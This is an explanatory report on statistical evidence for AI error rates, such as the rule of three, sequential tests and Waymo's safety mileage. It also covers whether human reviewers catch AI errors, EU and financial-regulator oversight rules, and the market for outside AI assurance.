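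Statisticians usually rule out an error rate if it would produce a run with no errors less than 5% of the time. For n independent cases, the highest error rate p that is not ruled out solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations without any deaths. By this rule, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 cases without an error, or 0.6% after 500. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

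The result is an upper limit, not an estimate, so the program's true error rate may be much lower than 3/n. The 5% means that a clinic using this method many times would set the limit too low at most once in 20 times.

### Missed errors and late outcomes

The rule assumes that the clinic's doctor notices every error. If she notices only a share s of them, she finds errors at a rate of s × p, where p is the true error rate. A run of n cases with no noticed errors limits s × p to 3/n, so the limit on p is 3/(s × n). If she notices half of the errors, 500 clean cases support a limit of 1.2%, not 0.6%. If she approves everything without looking, s is zero and her clean record supports no limit.

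The clinic can't estimate s from one reviewer's record, because a low error count could mean a good program or an inattentive doctor. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) shows that if two inspectors independently check the same sample, their results can be used to estimate both the defect rate and how much each inspector misses. The arithmetic is simplest if the clinic also records which errors both doctors found. Suppose one doctor finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and ten errors are on both lists. The second doctor caught ten of the first doctor's 20, so she probably notices about half of all errors, and the 15 she found suggest a total of about 30. Together the doctors found 25, so both missed about five. The true number is higher if some errors are hard for any doctor to see. If neither doctor finds any errors, there is nothing to compare, and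 the clinic would have to plant some known mistakes.

Late outcomes have the same effect as missed errors. Suppose one in five eventual defaults happens in the first year of the loan. If a bank has made 100 loans and seen no default after a year, the limit on the eventual default rate is 3/(0.2 × 100), or 15%, rather than 3%. The bank has to estimate the one-in-five figure from older loans, and a recession could change it. Credit officers can say immediately whether they agree with the model, but their agreement shows only that the model judges loans as they do. A bank could loosen supervision on that basis and still cap the size of loans until the first ones have been repaid or defaulted.

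### Groups, clusters and updates

A limit for all patients may not hold for a particular group. If 50 of the 500 clean cases came from patients with kidney disease, the limit for them is about 6%. Setting a separate limit for each group solves this problem, but with nine groups and a 5% risk of error in each, the chance that at least one limit is too low can reach 37%. One remedy, described in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), is to divide the 5% among the limits. With nine groups, the 3 in the rule of three then becomes about 5.2, and 250 clean cases in each group give a limit of 2.1%.

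A clinic can also be too pessimistic if it adds limits together. Suppose it checks the same 500 cases for three kinds of error and finds none. The limit is 0.6% for each kind, and it is still 0.6% for all three together because no case contained an error of any kind. A clinic that added the three limits might report 1.8% instead. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining limits from the rule of three makes the result increasingly pessimistic.

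Cases are not independent if they share a cause of error. A program that misreads one label from a pharmacy will probably misread the others, so the clinic learns less from 20 requests from that pharmacy than from 20 requests from different ones. Vets have the same problem with animals from one herd. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* corrects for this by multiplying the required sample by 1 + (b − 1) × ρ, where b is the number of cases from each cluster and ρ measures how alike the cases in a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In its example of a cattle infection, b is 20 and ρ is 0.09, so the required sample grows from 545 animals to 1,477.

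With the same values, 500 clean renewals from 25 pharmacies count as about 185 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.6% to 1.6%. If ρ were 1, they would count as only 25. The clinic can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because every case had the same result, so it has to take a value from earlier data or make a cautious guess. The simplest precaution is to take a few cases from each of many pharmacies.

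An update midway weakens the evidence too. In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini points out that the statistician's argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. If the developer changes the program after 400 of 500 clean cases and only the last 100 count, the limit for the new version is 3%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all the available information, on the grounds that being candid is better than being conservative. After a small change, the clinic might count each old case as half a new one, for the equivalent of 300 cases and a limit of 1%. The clinic, not the developer, should choose the discount, and should do so before seeing the new results.

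### When reviewers find a few errors

A record with errors can still give the clinic an upper limit on the error rate. The limit is the rate at which the clinic would see that many errors or fewer only 5% of the time. For one, two and five errors, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7, 6.3 and 10.5.

| Cases reviewed | Limit with no errors | With one error | With two errors | With five errors |
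|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.21% | 0.35% |

The developer often fixes the fault and asks the clinic to ignore the error. That is fair only if the clinic also discounts the clean cases from before the fix, since they came from the old version too.

Restarting the count after each error can also make a program look more accurate than it is. Suppose the clinic waits for 300 clean cases in a row, which would normally support an upper limit of 1% on the error rate. A program that is wrong exactly 1% of the time will produce such a run after about 1,900 cases on average, and a worse program will eventually produce one too. A clinic that checks its figures every week and stops as soon as they look good enough has the same problem, though it is harder to notice.

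### Stopping early

A sequential test lets the clinic check the results after every case without being misled. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the method during the Second World War. The clinic first chooses an error rate it would accept, say 0.5%, and one it would not, say 2%. It then keeps a running score of how much better the unacceptable rate fits the results than the acceptable rate does.

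The score starts at 1. A clean case has a probability of 98% if the error rate is 2% and 99.5% if it is 0.5%, so each clean case multiplies the score by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985. An error is four times as likely at the 2% rate, so each error multiplies the score by 4. The program passes if the score falls to 1/19 and fails if it rises to 19. These boundaries keep the chance of passing a program with a 2% error rate, or failing one with a 0.5% rate, at about 5%.

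A program that makes no errors passes after 194 cases. Each error adds about 91 clean cases to the number required, and a program that makes three errors in the first 80 cases fails. A program with a true error rate of 0.5% would need roughly 330 cases on average, whereas a fixed-length test with the same protection would need about 525 and allow five errors. The clinic could instead require 150 clean cases, which is enough to rule out a 2% error rate, but more than half of the programs with an acceptable rate of 0.5% would fail. A program with a rate between 0.5% and 2%, such as 1%, could pass or fail, so the clinic should choose the bad rate carefully.

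### Deaths and injuries on the road

Some harms are so rare that no supervised period could be long enough. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. Driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, 100 cars would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

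| What the cars have to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million |

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes, compared with an estimated 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance.

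Waymo's 271 million miles almost equal RAND's 275 million, but RAND and Waymo addressed different questions. RAND asked how many miles without a death would show that driverless cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Waymo compared injury crashes, which are far more common, and a difference as large as 82% would have shown up within a few million miles. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely rule out the human rate. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths. It counts them together with serious injuries, and crashes in that combined category were 95% less frequent than for human drivers. RAND also asked what test driving could prove before release, while most of Waymo's evidence comes from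 carrying the public and combines results from many versions of the software.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% if the company had not raised the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception, although Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses may count different kinds of crash.

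Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers and outside testers could not "drive their way to safety" and would also need simulations, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies. The same reasoning applies to rare dangers in medicine. If one renewal request in 500 involves a dangerous drug interaction, the clinic would have to supervise 150,000 requests to see 300 such cases. An assessor could put that many in a test set of 300.

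### Choosing the acceptable error rate

Percentages are easier to judge as numbers of people. A clinic with 400 renewals a week and an error rate of 0.6% would issue about 125 wrong renewals a year. That might be tolerable if each error meant supplying 60 days of tablets instead of 90, but not if each meant missing a drug interaction. The clinic therefore needs a separate limit for each serious kind of error. Lonkar proves that a weighted average can rank a system above one that does better on the error that matters most, and wants organisations to set their limits before they see the test results.

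Human performance is a natural standard, but the clinic has to decide which humans to compare the program with. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the area, including drunk and distracted ones, to measure the effect on current road safety. In other research it uses a stricter standard, an attentive, sober driver. The clinic could have a third doctor grade the program's shadow-mode decisions alongside those of its own doctors, without knowing which were which. It would need to repeat the comparison from time to time, because people improve too. US road deaths, for example, fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

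The clinic might accept a program slightly worse than its doctors if patients got their tablets sooner. Medical researchers call the largest acceptable difference a non-inferiority margin. Suppose the doctors and the program are both wrong 1% of the time, and the clinic will tolerate 1.5% from the program. An ordinary trial would need about 4,900 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the program is within the margin. A wider margin would make the trial shorter, but *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* warns that a margin set too wide can let a harmful treatment pass.

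Matching the average human may still not be enough. Waymo says its comparison with human drivers does not settle whether its cars are "safe enough", which it decides through a separate safety case before each release. But it also cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. Waymo gains from an early release, but if a system really is better, delaying it does allow avoidable harm, though this is not a reason to release a system that nobody has yet shown to be better.

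Under Lonkar's rule, human review is worth its cost if the program's error rate exceeds the error rate after review by more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. Suppose a review costs $10, a wrong renewal does $5,000 of harm on average, and 0.2% of renewals are still wrong after a doctor has checked them. Review is then worth its cost if the program's error rate is above 0.4%, and the clinic would need at least 750 error-free cases to show that the rate is lower. If the average harm were $50,000, the threshold would fall to 0.22% and the clinic would need about 1,360 such cases. The developer usually wants a lower estimate of harm, so the clinic or the regulator should set the estimate, preferably after asking patients.

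## Whether human supervisors catch the system's errors

A doctor's review of prescription renewals is worth the cost only if she catches a good share of the program's mistakes and adds few of her own. Many health policies are based on the assumption that she will. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Experiments and experience in public services suggest that reviewers often miss errors, though they do better in some conditions.

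### Why a reviewer may miss an error

Automation bias can cause errors of omission and commission. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a doctor doesn't look for a drug interaction because the renewal program didn't flag one. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice despite evidence against it. For example, a doctor approves a renewal even though her screen shows a poor kidney result. Experience gives only partial protection. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research by Alberdi and colleagues in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule a computer's wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

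Reviewers may also have too little time. Suppose the clinic gives its doctor an hour to review 60 renewals, and properly checking each patient's record takes three minutes. She can check 20 of them and has to trust the program on the other 40.

Rare errors are harder to catch because people stop expecting them. If the program is wrong once in 200 renewals and the doctor reviews 40 a day, she will see about one error a week. The EDPS warns that vigilance declines when errors are this rare, so improving a system can make people more likely to miss the errors that remain.

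Some reviewers have only the system's output to go on. A caseworker who sees a family's rank and a short explanation can judge whether the explanation sounds plausible, but she can't tell whether the income figure behind it is wrong. Explanations can even make reviewers' decisions less accurate. The EDPS describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and did so less accurately when the system gave a wrong recommendation with a simple, limited explanation.

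Other supervisors know that the system is wrong but can't easily overrule it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare claims with tax records, staff were supposed to check debt notices before they went out. Management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

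The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations install an automatic system because it does the work better than the operator, then ask the same operator to check that it is working. Even a well-supported doctor can't repeat a comparison of thousands of drug combinations in her head, so she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Reviewers also overrule the system when it is right. Physicians frequently dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. If a credit officer corrects 10 of a model's errors but overturns 20 sound decisions, the bank's lending gets worse.

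### Forty-eight doctors and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI malfunctioning and correct its errors. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI.

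The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited the AI's answers so that it became less reliable after every ten recordings. In the last ten, the AI was wrong every time, and the picture of the heart sound on the screen came from a different recording.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is a common proposal for reducing automation bias, because people who have already formed a view have something to compare with the AI's answer.

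| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11–20 | 60% | Above 60% |
| 21–30 | 50% | Above 50% |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58% |

Participants chose between two possible answers, and in the last ten recordings they accepted the AI's wrong answer 42% of the time. Cognitive forcing didn't help. In those recordings, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The accuracy of their first answers had not fallen during the experiment, so they could still judge the sounds as well as before, but they then changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

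After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Participants who answered first lost confidence in their own initial judgement sooner than they lost trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led doctors to doubt themselves rather than the system.

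Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. A person and an AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The participants did not meet the first standard in the opening block, when accepting every AI answer would have raised their accuracy by nine percentage points. They did not meet the second in the other three blocks, where their final answers were less accurate than the unaided first answers.

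The experiment was artificial, since doctors normally have a patient in front of them and other test results to consult. Everyone saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the decline. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the AI's wrong answers from that of the mismatched pictures, because the last block contained both. Each group had only 24 people, so the poor result for those who answered first is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm.

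Real systems also seldom fall from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. A slow decline might be even harder for a doctor to notice, since she would see only a few more errors each month. A clinic should calculate trends from its records rather than wait for a reviewer to report a change.

### When people and AI do better together

People can improve on a system's decisions, particularly when they are better at the task than the system is. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. But where people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the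 two together 90%.

This suggests that a credit officer can help most with cases like the decorator's, where she understands irregular income better than the model does. A doctor will probably add less by rechecking a long list of drug interactions. It also means that a reviewer can become less useful during the supervised period, because she finds fewer errors as the system improves, and her wrong corrections may start to outnumber the errors she catches.

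Independent information seems to help too. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to score reports of possible child neglect. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff overrode many of its errors. Besides the score, these staff knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's records. Police in London did worse with live facial recognition, judging the system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they really were.

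Reviewers who can spot an unfair decision may still not correct it. The EDPS describes a study by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, in which 1,400 professionals made lending or hiring decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness even when those interests were only implied. Credit officers, like a bank's validators, may therefore care more about bad loans than about mistaken refusals.

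### Loss of skill

AI can help people while they use it but leave them less able to work without it. An analysis of 43 clinical trials found that AI-assisted colonoscopies reveal more polyps than conventional ones, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. The trials compared doctors using AI with doctors working alone, so they don't show whether doctors using AI do better than AI alone.

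*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from about 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. If using AI did weaken the doctors' skills, it did so within months and among experienced doctors.

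Loss of skill can weaken supervision because a reviewer can only catch errors she recognises. A clinic's doctor who has approved renewals for two years without deciding any herself may catch fewer errors than she did at the start. The clinic could have her decide a sample of requests each week without seeing the program's answer, as in shadow mode. That would keep her in practice and show whether her accuracy was slipping.

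### Green's argument against oversight rules

Rules that require human oversight can do harm if the oversight doesn't work. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

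Green finds little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign off on each decision. Letting people override the system doesn't guarantee better decisions either. US judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and several studies found that judges made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

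Rules that require human supervision make flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency that doubts an algorithm's accuracy can reassure the public that a person makes the final decision, and so avoid asking whether it should use the algorithm at all. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of its algorithm for job seekers but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

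Oversight rules also shift blame from the people who chose a system to the people who check its results. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators' sloppy work, although he had acknowledged that the system misidentified people about 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match more carefully, but they had not chosen the system.

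A Wisconsin court case illustrates the contradiction that Green sees in such rules. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green argues that judges have no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and that if the score does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough to affect someone's freedom.

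Green would replace these rules with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first publish a written case for using the algorithm, including evidence that the proposed human supervision works. It could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. A city that wanted to rank families for housing would have to show, perhaps in a trial, that its caseworkers corrected ranking errors more often than they introduced them.

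Others reply that oversight can work if organisations design and test it. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, agree that vigilance alone is unreliable but suggest ways to design systems that support it. The law professor Nicholson Price told Michigan Law that a hospital should define the reviewer's task and monitor how well the person and the AI perform together over time. Green accepts that better design may help somewhat but doubts it can remove the problem.

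Both positions require evidence that the supervision works, but they differ mainly on who has to produce it and when. Green is right to want that evidence before launch in public services, where people usually can't go elsewhere. But an agency can't fully test how caseworkers will handle live decisions until they make some, so the approval should probably cover only a limited trial at first.

Small organisations may struggle with either approach. Price notes that wealthy hospitals such as Michigan's can put the most effort into designing oversight. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he has also argued for medical AI that works with minimal clinician supervision, backed by spot checks and audits of random samples. Such AI could bring care to places with too few doctors. But because these checks come after the fact, the AI would need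 much stronger evidence of accuracy before release.

### What European rules ask of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include most of those that assess a person's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

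Most global companies will have to comply by December 2027 with a law that requires someone who can override the AI system, according to McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*. McClune objects that workplaces penalise the person who does so. Under Robodebt, for example, an employee who stopped to check a debt notice would have fallen behind on her target.

Article 14 covers what overseers are able to do but sets no standard for how many errors they catch. A bank could give its credit officers a stop button, training and written authority to overrule the model, and never discover that they miss nine errors in ten. The provision on automation bias is probably the weakest, since Green cites research showing that the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the system's output.

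The EDPS considers oversight meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions, and effective only if it has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm. In addition to its four conditions for supervisors, it says organisations should give reviewers enough time, show them examples of the system's past failures, and make sure they don't suffer for overriding it. It also says external auditors should regularly examine how far reviewers depend on the system. One such audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, though the algorithm may usually have been right.

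### Why financial regulators put accountability first

In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board questioned the use of a human in the loop and argued that checking individual outputs is inadequate. Alexander reports that they want firms to assign responsibility for the whole process.

Agentic AI makes their argument stronger. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps, and errors may occur before staff can intervene, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. Suppose an agent reads the decorator's bank statements, sorts 400 transactions, requests a credit report and recommends a loan. If it counted a tax refund as income, the credit officer who approves the recommendation is unlikely to notice. She would have to check the sorting as well as the recommendation, which would take much of the time the agent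 was meant to save.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that banks and insurers raised the same problem in late 2025. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. The problem is real, though these firms also have a commercial interest in this view because reviewers are expensive.

Regulators still see a role for human review. The Financial Stability Board (FSB)'s consultation of June 2026 lists human approval of every decision as suitable where accuracy matters more than speed. The FSB also suggests human approval for an agent's riskiest actions, such as payments above a certain value, and a means of shutting the agent down. It accepts that machines may do much of the monitoring but wants institutions and individuals to keep ultimate accountability. The European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities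 to make sure that bankers adequately oversee work done by AI, including repetitive back-office tasks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026).

Holding a senior manager accountable for an AI system gives that manager a reason to pay for testing and enough reviewers. Accountability does not itself catch errors, and it works only if the accountable person controls the system's design and budget. The European Data Protection Supervisor uses researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a worker who takes the blame for a system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Credit officers are in this position when their bank holds them accountable for a model they can't change.

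### Testing the supervisor

A deployer can plant known errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. Airport security software does this by inserting pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately telling screeners whether they missed one. The EDPS recommends similar techniques for AI supervision because they keep people alert and help them learn. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) proposes that companies plant known errors, measure how often reviewers catch them and decide in advance when the system must defer to a person.

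The clinic could mix 40 deliberately wrong renewals into 2,000 real ones and have software cancel the planted ones after the doctor decides. If she catches 28, her measured detection rate is 70%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. The clinic can then use this rate to correct the program's error limit for mistakes she misses. The planted errors should resemble the program's real ones, since an absurd dose is easy to spot. They will probably also be more frequent than real errors and so make her more attentive. That is good for patients, but the clinic has to keep planting errors for the 70% to remain a fair estimate. The experience with X-ray images may not carry over fully to loans and prescriptions, where errors are more often matters of judgement.

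Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If a program makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and two doctors each override it 50 times, their override rates are the same, even though one may have caught every error and the other none.

| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides that correct an error | 40 | 5 |
| Overrides that spoil a right answer | 10 | 45 |
| Errors that the doctor misses | 10 | 45 |
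| Errors after review | 20 | 90 |

Both doctors have an override rate of 5%, but the first removes more than half of the errors and the second nearly doubles them. A clinic that set a target for overrides could not tell them apart. The FSB recommends investigating both staff who always approve an agent's recommendations and patterns of overrides that suggest the agent is badly misaligned with its task. It also wants firms to reward the quality of reviewers' decisions. To judge that quality, the clinic would need a third doctor to regrade a sample of overrides and approvals.

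The clinic could also use planted errors to test other remedies, by trying each one with half of its reviewers and seeing whether they catch more of the errors than the other half.

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Show reviewers the original records beside the system's answer | Encouraging in Allegheny County, though nobody there tested the records separately from staff experience |
| Limit the number of cases per hour | Indirect, from aviation research in which time pressure made automation bias worse |
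| Have reviewers decide before they see the answer | Mixed. Green cites experiments in which it helped, but Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit |
| Show reviewers past failures during training | Reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it |
| Add a second reviewer who cannot see the first one's decision | Can catch individual lapses, but both reviewers may trust the same wrong answer |

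Some failures are easier to detect from the organisation's records than from the cases any one reviewer sees. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers monitor shifts in how often a system reports a condition and in the patient groups it is used on. If the heart-sound AI usually labelled 20% of recordings abnormal and the figure rose to 35% in a week, a simple automatic alarm could prompt an investigation before any doctor became suspicious.

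Before testing its reviewers, the clinic should decide what it will do if they do badly. If its doctor catches only 30% of the planted errors, even with fewer cases and full records, her approval adds little protection. The clinic would then do better to remove the riskiest drugs from the program's list or have a doctor decide requests for them without the program's advice. Green would go further and stop using any algorithm that needs frequent correction and can't be improved.

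## What keeps outside checks from becoming routine

A clinic can plant test errors or shorten its renewal program's drug list without anyone's permission. An outside test of the program requires money, a competent assessor, the developer's cooperation and some agreement on what counts as a good result. Most deployers never ask for an outside test, so few learn how hard these are to find.

### Weak demand

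Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, researchers and campaign groups, argues in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* that organisations hire outside assessors when regulation, liability or their market pushes them to. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* summarises why so few do. Regulators seldom make their expectations clear. Deployers know little about what outside assessors offer or about the risks of newer systems, and they worry about exposing proprietary systems. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* cites fragmented regulation as another obstacle.

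Deployers also have a financial reason to wait for someone else to pay for a test. Suppose 200 clinics use the renewal program and a thorough test costs $40,000. If one clinic pays and publishes the report, the other 199 can read it for free. The clinics could split the cost evenly and pay $200 each, but someone would have to organise that.

At a workshop in Glasgow, Partnership on AI and the UK's National Physical Laboratory asked attendees which policies would do most to increase demand for AI assurance. Of the 76 who answered, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency through registers of AI uses and incident reports. Fewer chose insurance or legal protection for systems that had passed an assessment. About half of attendees (52%) named low demand as one of the field's biggest gaps. The poll covered only people at one workshop who were interested in assurance, and some of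 them would earn more if the law required their services. Deployers who don't hire assessors might have answered differently.

Laws can create demand for auditors, but New York City's experience with hiring tools shows that employers may ignore or avoid a badly enforced rule. The White House accord is also creating some demand because its signatories have agreed to hire auditors. Those companies can pay far more than a clinic, so in the short term they may draw experienced assessors away from hospitals and banks.

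### What European law lets developers assess themselves

The EU's AI Act seldom requires an outside assessor for the high-risk AI systems that banks and cities use. A developer, which the Act calls a "provider", must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it or putting it into service, and Article 43 sets out who checks this.

| Use | Who assesses the system beforehand | When the duties apply |
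|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Deciding eligibility for public benefits | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Screening job applicants | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Identifying people by face or other biometrics | The developer if it has fully applied officially recognised standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical software that already needs a notified body's certificate | The notified body | 2 August 2028 |

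The EU agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties to these dates, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The duties would otherwise have applied from August 2026 for the first four uses and from August 2027 for medical software.

In a self-assessment, the developer checks its own quality management, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it built the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity. A bank that built the decorator's loan model could do all this with its own staff. The bank has a reason to be careful, because authorities can inspect the model later and penalise a false declaration. But the authorities would probably need a complaint or a suspicion to pick that bank out of thousands. Public agencies and lenders must also assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before using it, and they may do this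 themselves.

The European Commission can extend notified bodies' checks to credit scoring, benefits and the other self-assessed uses without a new law. It must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A lack of capacity could delay the extension for a long time, because notified bodies have little reason to train staff for checks that nobody has to buy.

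### Scarce skills and the UK's plan for a profession

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted 524 firms in the country's AI assurance market, with an estimated 12,500 employees. It valued the market at about £1 billion and thought it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. But independent assessors make up a fairly small part of the market, and buyers can't easily tell which ones are good. People can already earn certificates in AI assurance, but no organisation accredited by UKAS issues them.

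Assurance firms told the government that they struggled to find people with all the skills the work requires. Someone assessing the housing list, for example, needs to understand machine learning, equality law and how a housing office works. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found that firms mostly train AI auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use.

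The government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering qualified individuals, certifying particular methods such as a test for bias, and accrediting whole firms. Accrediting firms is difficult because UKAS needs standards to judge them against, and few exist yet. Assurance firms also do such varied work that one set of requirements would hardly fit them all. UKAS is piloting accreditation for bodies that certify a company's AI management system under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Like the Joint Commission's certificate for hospitals, this certificate covers how an organisation manages AI and doesn't include an error rate for any product.

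Certifying methods could give the impression that experts agree on the best test for bias when they don't. A firm might also keep using an outdated test to avoid applying for certification again.

The government therefore chose to start with the people who assess AI. It promised to bring together a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map what information assessors need. Registration or certification would come later, perhaps beginning with auditors because auditing is relatively mature. The roadmap sets no date for that step. This order makes sense because a credit specialist who can test a loan model is useful even before anyone agrees on a standard. But the bank's customers can't tell from her qualification whether her employer gave her enough hours to do the job.

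A profession also needs a way to remove bad assessors. Partnership on AI recommends that the professional body publish a list of its members, investigate complaints and deregister members where appropriate. Partnership on AI also suggests that membership agreements let the body see client information. Otherwise, an assessor accused of writing a lenient report could refuse to show her evidence by saying it belongs to the client.

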